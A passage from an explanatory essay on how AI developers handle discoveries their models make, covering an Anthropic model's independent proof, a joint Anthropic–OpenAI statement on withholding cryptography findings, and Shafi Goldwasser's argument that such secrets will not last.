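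Anthropic's model found its algorithm before OpenAI published anything, so it did not copy OpenAI's proof. The two companies were apparently close to equal at this kind of mathematics, and OpenAI could not have kept the result from Anthropic by staying silent. But this is only one problem, a famous one that both companies had good reason to try, and it gives no information about developers further behind. The quick simplifications show how fast a proof spreads once it is published, though a published proof doesn't reveal how to build the model that found it.

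Developers can also hold discoveries back, as they have in cryptography. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, the two companies announced that they had restricted access to some of their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They had already told the US government about the weaknesses they found. Anthropic had published four other cryptography papers a few days earlier, so the companies were choosing which results to release.

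It is too early to tell how long the secret will last. That same month, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Even if nobody leaks them, a rival with a similar model may find the same weaknesses.
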